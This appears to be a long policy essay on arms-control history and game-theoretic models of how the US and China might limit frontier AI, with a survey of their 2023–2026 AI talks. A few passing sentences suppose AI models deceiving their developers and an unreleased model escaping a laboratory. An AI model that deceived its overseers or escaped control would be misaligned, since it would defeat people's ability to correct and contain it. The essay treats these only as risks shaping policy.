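Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met at Reykjavik in October 1986. By the last afternoon they had agreed to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to halve their strategic weapons in the first five. Reagan then said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied, "We can eliminate them."

The talks failed over where the Americans could test SDI. Gorbachev wanted to confine the work to laboratories for the ten years. Reagan would accept only the testing that the ABM Treaty permitted, and since 1985 his administration had claimed the treaty permitted tests of new technologies such as space lasers. According to the State Department's *Cold War* (1986), the American record of the session, Reagan asked Gorbachev to give way as a personal favour, because he had promised Americans not to give up SDI. Gorbachev said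 people at home would call him a fool if he agreed.

Neither man's position depended only on what he thought the weapon could do. Reagan admitted that the United States might never build SDI, perhaps because of the cost. The ten years would have ended in 1996, before Velikhov's commission expected even a prototype. Gorbachev's scientists had also told him that decoys and extra warheads could defeat any defence cheaply (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006, *The Reykjavik File*). By his experts' estimates, Gorbachev was turning down enormous cuts to prevent tests that were unlikely to produce a working weapon within the ten years.

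But those estimates could have been wrong, and Gorbachev would have given up his missiles while the Americans learned how to stop them. Reagan had offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev did not believe him. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the Americans that their proposal required "an exceptional level of trust".

Each side also saw the other's demand as an attack on what it valued. Gorbachev said during the talks that he was not trying to bury SDI. Reagan later wrote in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian) that the focus of the whole Soviet package was "killing" it.

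### Untying the package

The Soviet position began to soften within weeks. On 30 October the Politburo discussed allowing tests in the air and at sites on the ground, though still not in space. Tests in space were what Reagan and Gorbachev had argued about, so Savranskaya and Blanton overstate the change when they say that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula. In any case, the Iran-Contra scandal soon weakened Reagan and removed some of his key aides.

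The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, argued at a Moscow forum in February 1987 that SDI would never amount to much militarily. He said the Soviet Union should therefore stop making arms cuts conditional on limits to SDI. Gorbachev later said the forum had impressed him. He also said a system to counter SDI would cost a tenth of what the Americans were investing.

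Doubt about SDI made this step safe, but it was urgent for political reasons. On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him the strongest known argument for separating the issues, which hardly mentioned SDI or Soviet security, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). Yakovlev argued that Reagan was weak and had two years left in office, and that Moscow was about to damage its image in Europe by resuming nuclear tests. The next day the Politburo agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately.

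In December Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviets accepted the unequal cuts because the American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets within minutes. The Americans had proposed inspections at "any time and place", and were surprised when the Soviets agreed and offered to go further.

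According to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000), Moscow kept negotiations on strategic missiles tied to SDI until September 1987. By then it had detailed plans for countermeasures, which the Politburo had requested two days after Reykjavik and the military and the defence industry had presented in July. They included shorter rocket burns, decoys, weapons to attack satellites, and a missile that would split into as many as ten parts early in its flight. Moscow never deployed most of this, but with the plans it no longer had to rely on an American promise about SDI.

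The US Congress gave Moscow a second safeguard. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned Reagan that SDI would lose much of its funding if he reinterpreted the ABM Treaty to allow tests in space. Senators largely imposed the limit on space testing that Gorbachev had failed to get at Reykjavik.

Some Americans credit SDI with forcing the Soviet Union to make concessions. Gerold Yonas, its first chief scientist, writes in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that he has always felt it played some part in ending the Cold War. Podvig finds that SDI mostly hindered arms cuts. He sees no sign in the Soviet papers that Moscow ever meant to trade its missiles for limits on SDI, because it wanted the cuts anyway and treated SDI as an obstacle to them. Moscow agreed to the INF Treaty only after it stopped insisting on limits to SDI, which supports his view. But his evidence comes largely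 from one official's papers, and SDI clearly occupied a great deal of Gorbachev's attention.

### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) reports that both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. In November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. A few months later he also gave up toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Time's *Banning the Germs* reported that the Pentagon had argued it needed to match Soviet capabilities, but Nixon overruled it.

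Nixon's public case was that germs made poor weapons because they act slowly, depend on the weather and can spread back to the attacker. But secret American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, therefore calls Nixon's message misleading. According to the review, American planners may plausibly have feared that poor countries would acquire germs as a cheap substitute for an atomic bomb, and wanted to persuade them that the effort was pointless. The review adds that Nixon was under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam.

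Nixon himself doubted that America needed biological weapons. William Safire, his speechwriter, recalled asking him whether the country should keep a few germs as a deterrent. Nixon replied that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would respond with nuclear weapons. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads could give up even effective biological weapons without losing much.

### A treaty without inspectors

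Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and Nixon supported it. Moscow first insisted on banning both together, then accepted a separate treaty in March 1971. As in 1987, separating the issues made agreement possible. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins for hostile purposes but provides for no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

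Inspections would have been difficult, because a factory that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and Moscow had always resisted letting foreigners in. The British accepted that nobody could properly verify a ban but thought a ban was still worth having. Washington had little reason to fight over verification. White House tapes from the week of the signing record Nixon calling the Convention silly and saying it didn't mean anything.

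A government that doubts a weapon will matter can give it up easily, but for the same reason it sees little point in inspections. Suppose it thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that biological weapons would ever matter in a war, and expects to lose 1,000 units if they did and only its enemy had them. Its own stock is then worth at most 20 units, so it gives the stock up readily. If it also thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to cheat, inspections that would prevent cheating are worth only 10 units to it, and it won't insist on them if arguing for them would do it 30 units of harm. If the true chance that biological weapons would matter is 40 per cent, those inspections were worth 200 units.

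When Nixon ordered the destruction of the American stocks, he also gave up the chance to offer them in exchange for inspections. The Soviet Union therefore did not have to choose between opening its laboratories and facing American germ weapons.

Soon after signing, Moscow greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons and tried to engineer germs that would resist antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The Americans suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected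 to Britain in 1989.

### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating?

Some who ran the programme say they were sure the Americans had a secret one too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement. He says he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and found no programme.

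The suspicion was understandable. American defensive research continued, and from outside it could look much like work on weapons. A Soviet official who knew of the American field trials would also have had reason to wonder why Washington was giving up such effective weapons. American intelligence may have increased the suspicion, undermining a treaty that the US government was negotiating. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation at the missile talks, later wrote that the FBI had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American germ programme.

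But Alibek's account doesn't show that this belief caused the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and in the early 1970s leading biologists were promising its leaders that genetic engineering would produce much better ones. Officials who were breaking a treaty also had an obvious reason to tell their staff that the other side was breaking it too. Alibek writes that after his visit, his superiors still wanted a report accusing the Americans. The records of the leaders' decisions remain largely closed. Most likely, many Soviet scientists sincerely believed the Americans were cheating, but their leaders would probably have wanted the weapons anyway.

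Inspections might have helped in either case. They would have made a large Soviet programme harder to hide and given honest Soviet officials a way to find out that the American one had ended.

### What separated the treaties from the failures

Each side's ability to see what the other was building mattered a great deal. An ABM system needs huge radars, which satellites can photograph. When the Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty didn't allow it, the Americans noticed and complained for years. They had no comparable way to spot a biological weapons laboratory inside a pharmaceutical company. Frontier AI falls in between, because satellites can see data centres but often can't show what they are used for.

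It also mattered whether a government that wanted the ban to work still feared the weapon. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union both took intermediate-range missiles seriously, and they agreed to intrusive inspections. The Soviet Union valued biological weapons more than the United States did and intended to cheat on the ban, while the United States did not care enough about the weapons to check for compliance.

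At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev each needed the other to accept his view of SDI in writing. The INF Treaty became possible when Moscow dropped this requirement, which it could do because it had an inexpensive way to counter SDI if the Americans went ahead.

But a dispute can resurface after it is set aside. When the Soviet Union signed the first treaty to cut strategic weapons, in 1991, it declared that the cuts would last only as long as the ABM Treaty did. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, and von Hippel writes that the link between defences and arms cuts has since returned and is holding up nuclear disarmament.

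## When two states that disagree can agree to limit frontier AI

Nixon gave up germ weapons without asking for anything in return because he thought the United States did not need them. For the same reason, a government that doubts that AGI is near or decisive may well ask for very little in return for accepting a limit on frontier training. But an agreement also needs the government that believes it is, and that government would be giving up something it values highly.

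### The price of a limit

The contest model, in which each side's chance of winning is its share of total spending, gives a rough idea of what each government would want in return for accepting a ban. If a believer values the prize at 100 and a doubter values it at 25, the believer expects to gain 64 by racing and the doubter expects to gain 1. If a ban ended the race and nobody got the prize, the believer would want at least 64 in return and the doubter at least 1, each by its own estimate of what the prize is worth.

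| The rival | What the believer expects from racing | What the rival expects from racing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts, and both know it | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| Now believes, and both know it | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Now believes, but hides it | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The believer will sign only if it fears a catastrophe enough to outweigh the 64 it gives up by signing. Suppose it counts losing control of AI as a loss of 400. If it thinks the race carries a 10 per cent risk of this, a ban reduces its expected loss by 40, so it prefers to race. If it thinks the risk is 20 per cent, a ban reduces its expected loss by 80, so it signs.

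In this example, a ban can become easier to agree on once Beijing comes to believe in the prize, so hurrying to make a deal before then may not help Washington. A ban would have to be worth 25 to Beijing instead of 1, but only 25 to Washington instead of 64, because racing against an equal costs more and succeeds less often. If Washington expected to lose 40 to a catastrophe, it would therefore refuse a ban while Beijing doubted and accept one after Beijing changed its mind. Beijing would then accept too if it also expected to lose 40. If it expected to lose only 5, it would want another 20 in return.

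The worst time to negotiate is when Beijing has secretly changed its mind. Washington still thinks racing is worth 64, although it is really worth 24. Beijing expects to gain 36 from racing. Announcing its new belief would reduce that expected gain to 25 but might persuade Washington to accept a ban. If Beijing expected to lose 50 to a catastrophe, it would have good reason to make the announcement.

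These figures are for giving up the prize altogether, but many proposals would only delay it. If the race stopped for two years and then resumed where it had left off, a believer that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year would lose only about 6 of its expected gain of 64. A slowdown that preserved the believer's lead could benefit both sides. If both halved their spending, the believer from 16 to 8 and the doubter from 4 to 2, their chances of winning would not change, but the believer's expected gain would rise to 72 and the doubter's to 3.

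The contest also leaves out the fear of a rival's victory, which can make a doubter race as hard as a believer. A doubter that values winning at 25 but expects to lose 75 if its rival wins would expect to end up 50 worse off than if nobody had won. It would therefore be eager for a ban. The contest also omits cheating and companies that would keep racing for their own reasons.

### Stopping when the other side might not

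Two governments that both want to stop may still fail to if neither can see what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers, which could be companies or countries. Each improves its technology at a steady pace until it stops for good. Its income rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either developer is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both incomes, and this risk depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning from what they have built.

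If each developer sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before the point where a developer would no longer gain by going on, even if its rival stood still. A developer that stops there knows that the other will see it and stop too, so neither has a reason to go further. Competition still makes the outcome more dangerous. With numbers from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a developer whose rival never started would stop at a technology level of 1.9. Two rivals can go on to 3.5, where the rate of disaster is almost twice as high.

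The outcome can be much worse if a stop takes time to detect, because the developer that stops first falls behind until the other notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. In another example, stopping together is worth 10 times a developer's current income per period, racing until disaster is worth about 1.2 times, and stopping alone while the rival never stops is worth about 0.7 times. If a stop takes more than 15 periods to detect on average, neither developer gains by stopping first against a rival that races until it sees a stop. Both may then race until disaster, although both would much rather stop together. With fast enough detection, they always stop eventually, but they go somewhat too far because each would rather stop second. They overshoot less as detection gets faster.

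Distrust does more damage than delay. If each developer suspects strongly enough that its rival is the kind that will never stop, the only possible outcome is that they race until disaster. With moderate trust, they might both stop immediately or race until disaster. With high trust, they could still race forever, but the maximum chance of this falls as trust rises.

Faster detection can make disaster more likely before it makes it less likely. In the same example, suppose each developer thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods to detect on average, the two can still stop at the same moment, because continuing until they had proof of the other's stop would be too risky. If detection takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, the risk of waiting for proof is low enough that both wait, so neither stops and disaster is certain.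 Below 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow. Even with instant detection, however, Fudenberg and Koh's formula guarantees only that two willing developers will race to disaster no more than about 30 per cent of the time.

Fudenberg and Koh give both developers the same income and the same knowledge of the danger, so they do not model a believer and a doubter. But a government that doubts the danger would behave much like the rival that never stops, because it would see no reason to stop, while one that doubts only the prize would stop readily. If Washington can't tell which kind of doubter it faces, the mere suspicion that its rival doubts the danger might keep it racing.

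Two of their assumptions may make stopping look easier or more useful than it is. The first is that a stop is permanent. Real pauses can end, and the threat to resume could support either an earlier stop or a longer race. The second is that the danger ends when development stops. Advanced AI might remain dangerous afterward, and then even a high level of danger would give developers no reason to stop unless going further would increase it.

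### Doubt about the prize and doubt about the danger

Roussel and colleagues, who found that a leader might pause while its rival raced, also calculated how bad a catastrophe has to be, relative to the value of winning safely, before both states will pause. They plot results for two levels of technological uncertainty. At the lower level, two evenly matched states that see no benefit in coming second will both race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause as well. Above 8.9 times, each will pause whatever the other does.

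In this model, a pause makes development safe but still lets one state win the prize, so the leader keeps its advantage. A leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning is therefore always willing to pause if its rival does. The trailing state is harder to persuade, because racing while the leader pauses would raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. It will pause only if it considers a catastrophe at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good.

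Roussel and colleagues give both states the same values and leave differing beliefs to future work. But each state's threshold depends only on its own values, so their formula still applies when one state is a doubter. Suppose the state behind thinks that coming second is 75 per cent as good as winning. It will match the leader's pause even if it considers a catastrophe only 0.14 times as bad as winning is good. If it cares as much about winning as the leader does but doubts the danger, it will race. A pause would therefore be easier if China doubted the advantage of winning and harder if it doubted the danger.

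This makes the *Qiushi* warning about human survival a better sign for an agreement than any Chinese statement of doubt about AGI. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing generally, but their evidence is mostly polls of Americans, expert statements and international summits, which reveal little about what Chinese leaders think.

### How a leader could promise not to use its lead

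If a pause preserves the American lead, China also has to consider what the United States would do with it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models a government that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and may or may not want to use it against others. The government can first signal restraint, and another state then decides whether to attack before the government gains that advantage.

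A government cannot show that it is peaceful just by spending money on a signal, because a government that plans to dominate others gains even more from avoiding an attack and would spend the same amount. A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise can work, but it must be at least as large as the gains from domination. If domination is worth 80 to an aggressive government, a penalty of 50 will not stop it, but a penalty of 80 will. With the larger penalty, the other state no longer needs to know whether the government is aggressive.

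Penalties that large are hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominates the world has less to fear from foreign anger. A sum that seems enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. A later president might also feel differently about the promise. One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is to keep many American AI chips in a country that Washington does not control. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.

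Partial reassurance may still be enough to prevent an attack. If China would lose 20 by attacking the American project and saw a 30 per cent chance of losing 100 to a decisive American lead, it would attack, because its expected loss from waiting would be 30. If it came to think that Washington was only 60 per cent likely to use such a lead, that expected loss would fall to 18 and it would hold back. This helps with a rival that half believes in AGI, though a firm doubter would need no reassurance.

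### Why a doubter might refuse a cheap deal

Inspections cost money and expose secrets, and a country sceptical about AGI gets little in return. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that a pause can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In his example, each country puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. Monitoring that gives a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable. It costs each country about 0.9, less than the 1.5 each gains from cooperating.

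Gan gives both countries the same values, but if the values differ, a country that doubts the risks could spoil the agreement. If it puts the three risks at only 2, 3 and 7 per cent, its gain from cooperating falls to 0.75. It also becomes more tempted to cheat, because it sees little danger in doing so, and the monitoring needed to deter it would cost each country about 2.3. The two countries' combined gains would not cover the total cost, even if the other country offered to pay all of it.

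A country that accepts the danger but doubts the value of winning the race causes a different problem. Suppose it values control over the outcome at 1, instead of the 4 in Gan's example. It gets 1.15 by complying and 0.8 by cheating undetected, so the believer can trust it without inspections. But if it caught the believer cheating, it would get 0.1 by returning to the race and 0.6 by staying out. Its threat to resume racing is therefore not credible, and a believer that knows this can cheat without fear of a response.

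A doubter may also suspect that the offer is a trick. After years of American chip controls, Beijing could easily see a cap on training as another attempt to hold it back. Because the doubter expects to gain so little from an honest agreement, a small suspicion is enough to deter it. If it would gain 3 from an honest deal and lose 20 from a dishonest one, it should sign only if it is at least 87 per cent sure that the offer is honest. A state that would gain 40 and faces the same possible loss needs to be only 33 per cent sure.

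Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could halt its own development first, to gain time for negotiations and to show that it takes the danger seriously. A halt would be better evidence than a speech, because a government that wanted a treaty only to protect its lead would not want to let that lead shrink. Gan estimates that a leader six months ahead could stop for about 12 months before the follower caught up, since in his example most of the follower's progress comes from the leader's work. The halt could still fail to persuade Beijing if the United States kept its chip controls in place throughout.

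Finally, the offer might remove the doubt that made it easy to accept, because a government that proposes to give up a race it is winning must think that something important is at stake. Patell and Guest warn that some measures meant to show restraint, such as new rules for secret AI weapons, could be taken as evidence that such weapons are on the way, but they think this evidence would be weak enough for the benefits to outweigh the risk.

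A believer that wants to keep racing, by contrast, has an incentive not to convince its rival. *The Disagreement Dividend* (Bonomi 2024) models two people who disagree about whether a technology works, where the sceptic changes her mind if she sees a breakthrough that only the optimist thought possible. The optimist works harder to produce one if the two benefit from each other's success, but holds back if one's success harms the other. In one numerical example, the optimist's effort is 0.40 alongside another optimist, 0.48 with a sceptical partner and 0.32 with a sceptical rival. The theory is not specific to AI, and American companies have customers to impress whatever Beijing concludes. But a government that wants to keep racing might well prefer its laboratories to keep their most startling models secret, although those models could also show Beijing why a limit was needed.

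When Washington proposes limits on frontier AI, the lesson Beijing draws from the offer matters as much as whether it changes its mind about AGI. Evidence that models deceive their developers would make Beijing more afraid of losing control of AI, while talk of permanent dominance would make it want to win the race.

### Mutual caps

The simplest agreement sets the same limit on training for both sides. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require inspectors to monitor any training run above 10²² operations. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform that many operations in about a week. The treaty would also forbid anyone from using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. These limits are low enough to affect a company that adapts a model for its factories, so even a government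 that wanted AI mainly for industry would give up something it values.

A cap also becomes less effective as methods improve, because better methods get more out of the same computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to address this by restricting research as well. Inspectors would then have to know what scientists were working on, which a doubter would find even harder to justify.

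Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that governments keep a cap in place for a fixed period and set up a new organisation at the start of it. When the period ended, this organisation would specify the conditions under which development could safely continue. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. This makes it easier for a state sceptical of AGI to join, since it can leave if the limit turns out to be pointless, but it could also leave on the same terms if it came to believe in AGI.

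Finke assumes that the signatories would have similar beliefs about AI's benefits and would fear it about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He thinks the fear of nuclear war made states accept international nuclear inspections. His design is therefore better suited to two states that both believe in AGI and fear it than to a pair in which one state doubts it.

A mutual pause also becomes harder to sustain over time. Chips keep improving and accumulating, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but one that cheats two years in needs less than six. The agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling that cost rules out an agreement from the start.

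Some proposals need much longer than Gan's 19 months. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the "verified slowdown" is meant to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. *Introducing Plan A* explains that Washington accepts joint regulation with China after realising that it has no control while the race continues. Gan's figure depends on invented values, but it suggests that a five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring or a much greater gain from cooperating.

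### Limits that wait for a capability

Two governments that disagree about the future can agree on what to do if one of them proves right, without either first persuading the other. They could promise to stop training once a model can, for example, carry out AI research without human help. Suppose each government would lose 30 units of value if this limit took effect. A doubter that sees a 5 per cent chance of that happening during the treaty's lifetime expects to lose 1.5 units by signing. A believer that puts the chance at 70 per cent expects to lose 21, but also expects the treaty to protect it when protection matters most.

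The weakness is that the model that triggers the limit could also change the doubter's mind about AGI. Keeping a promise that meant giving up 1.5 when Beijing made it would then mean giving up 30, and racing might look more attractive than ever. The two governments would therefore need to have inspections, chip registers and the power to shut down data centres ready in advance. Barnett and Scher call this capacity an "Off Switch" and argue that governments should build it even if they disagree about whether to use it, since it would also help against terrorists. That is probably the best argument for getting a doubter to pay for inspections, because it holds whatever the doubter believes about AGI.

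The governments would also need to agree on whether a model had reached the limit. The laboratory that built it would know first and might have reasons to hide the fact. Rendall and colleagues expect even people trying to act responsibly to disagree about what is safe. A test of a narrow skill, such as breaking into a defended network, would leave less room for argument than a test for AGI, but it might miss a dangerous model whose strengths lay elsewhere.

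### Restraint in exchange for chips or markets

A believer could also pay the doubter to stay out of the race. In the contest, the doubter's departure would raise the believer's expected gain from 64 to almost 100, so the believer could offer up to 36, while the doubter would lose only 1 by leaving. This is much easier to arrange than a ban, but it leaves the believer free to build whatever it wants. American companies would still be racing one another, and the danger of losing control would remain.

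Barnett and Scher list ways governments could bring others into an agreement, including offering a share of AI's benefits or access to models, and threatening sanctions. Chips are probably what Chinese companies want most, but offering them in return for restraint is risky because a government that changed its mind could use them to race. Remote access to computing power would be safer. Washington could again let Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres if they stayed below an agreed training limit, and cut off any that exceeded it.

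Beijing might refuse to depend on a service that Washington can withdraw, since it has already limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chip to help its own chipmakers. Offering computing power or trade also works only while Beijing sees second place as a loss of sales and influence. No amount of either would be enough if Beijing came to think that losing would leave it at America's mercy.

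## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue on AI and promised a channel for reporting serious incidents. Washington says they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. A government could accept all of this without believing that AGI is near or decisive. The two countries have not agreed on any limit on frontier AI.

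### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2023 both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Two weeks later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to start government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva the following May but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions.

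Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that they wanted to develop military AI prudently.

Neither side gave up much by promising human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this its policy in 2022, and China was not known to want a machine to launch its missiles. A government that doubts AI's abilities can make this promise at least as easily as one that believes in them, because the less it trusts AI, the more reason it has to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. The promise doesn't stop either country from using AI to interpret radar data or recommend targets, and neither can inspect the other's command system.

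Xi raised AI again when he met Donald Trump in South Korea in October 2025. He listed it as an area for cooperation, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, according to Fortune (2025).

### The dialogue and the incident channel

On 20 September 2026, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met in New York for trade talks that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which the White House announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (superintelligence) and a channel for incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

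The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term that in Washington now covers any AI system. But the Chinese government used "AI" throughout its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts side by side, and they are nearly identical apart from this difference in terms.

The White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Washington had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. The Chinese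 business site Huxiu reports that the two sides had not agreed on who would decide which incidents qualify, and that Beijing did not want Washington to set the threshold alone.

A near miss earlier in the year shows why even a doubter might want such a channel. According to Huxiu's retelling of an 18 September CNN report, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

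Huxiu suggests that this episode led to the channel, noting that the New York talks began two days after CNN's story. The dates alone are weak evidence, and neither government has linked the two. But American officials would have known about the mistake since the spring, so they had time to consider it before the talks. The danger came from an ordinary chatbot's error and had nothing to do with AGI.

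The channel may work less well for the incidents that worry believers most. A government should send a prompt warning if preventing a misunderstanding matters more to it than the embarrassment and the loss of any secrets the warning would reveal. By that test, it should report that its chatbot has misidentified a ship, but it might keep quiet if an unreleased model has just escaped from a laboratory, because the warning would reveal to its rival how capable that model is.

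The talks also left out the hardest disputes. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said chip export controls were not on the agenda. Beijing came to the talks even though American agencies had accused six Chinese companies on 8 September of distilling American models. Moscow made a similar choice in 1987, when it agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from the dispute over Reagan's missile defense program. That led to a treaty with inspections, whereas the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*).

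The countries did make some progress on ordinary military risks, agreeing to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The memorandum could be as useful as the AI channel if another chatbot misidentifies a ship.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. This time he spoke of "joint guardrails", but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails", which may be a translation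 back into English, and also has no details from him. Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into what it meant.

Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes. He also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

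If humans must take part in every decision, an army can't use a drone that chooses its own targets. But if they must take part only in launching a major operation, a general could order an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose targets themselves. Neither rule would have prevented the near miss with the cargo ship, because people ordered that operation after trusting a chatbot.

The Chinese record is shorter. In Xinhua's Russian-language account, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen contacts and coordination, prevent risks from AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. Xinhua did not mention military decisions in that passage. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Bessent may have described a conversation accurately, but Beijing hasn't publicly committed to his version. In *Trump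 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

Xi's sentence is broader than Bessent's claim because it covers all AI, not only weapons. It could reflect the fear of losing control that *Qiushi* had described three days earlier, or an older concern with political control. In September China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, publicly warned that AI could threaten the country's political and ideological security. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, concluded that the regime worries most about AI turning against it, not about rogue AI ending humanity. The *Qiushi* essay, published two months later, makes that conclusion look too simple, but officials could easily hold both fears.

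### Which steps need a belief in AGI

A government that doubts AGI is near or decisive could take the steps agreed so far for its own reasons. The steps not yet agreed would require it to give something up and would protect it only from dangers it considers remote.

| Step | What a doubter would gain | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Protection from faulty software | Both governments affirmed it in 2024 |
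| Human involvement in major military operations | The same | Bessent reports an agreement, but China has not published one |
| Warnings about serious AI incidents | Fewer crises caused by mistakes | Agreed, without public rules |
| Sharing ways to test new models | Safer products and a look at the rival's methods | Bessent expected the dialogue to cover it |
| Keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals | Protection from attacks with existing AI | Fits the dialogue on risks, but neither side has published a commitment |
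| Limits on the largest training runs | Little, while losing better models | No agreement |
| Limits on AI that improves itself | Little, unless it fears losing control | No agreement |

Action against misuse by third parties is the most likely next step. Criminals can already use AI to find weaknesses in software, and neither government wants a terrorist group to use it to design a biological weapon. But such action could still cause a dispute, because the obvious measures include restricting open-weight models, which Chinese companies publish more readily than American companies do. Bessent also calls Chinese models themselves dangerous and argues that America's lead is the best defence against them.

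A doubter that feared losing control of AI might still want limits on training or self-improvement.

### China's proposals and how Washington reads them

Beijing has offered more than Washington has on global AI governance. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported every country's equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and Xi promoted the idea at a summit in South Korea that November.

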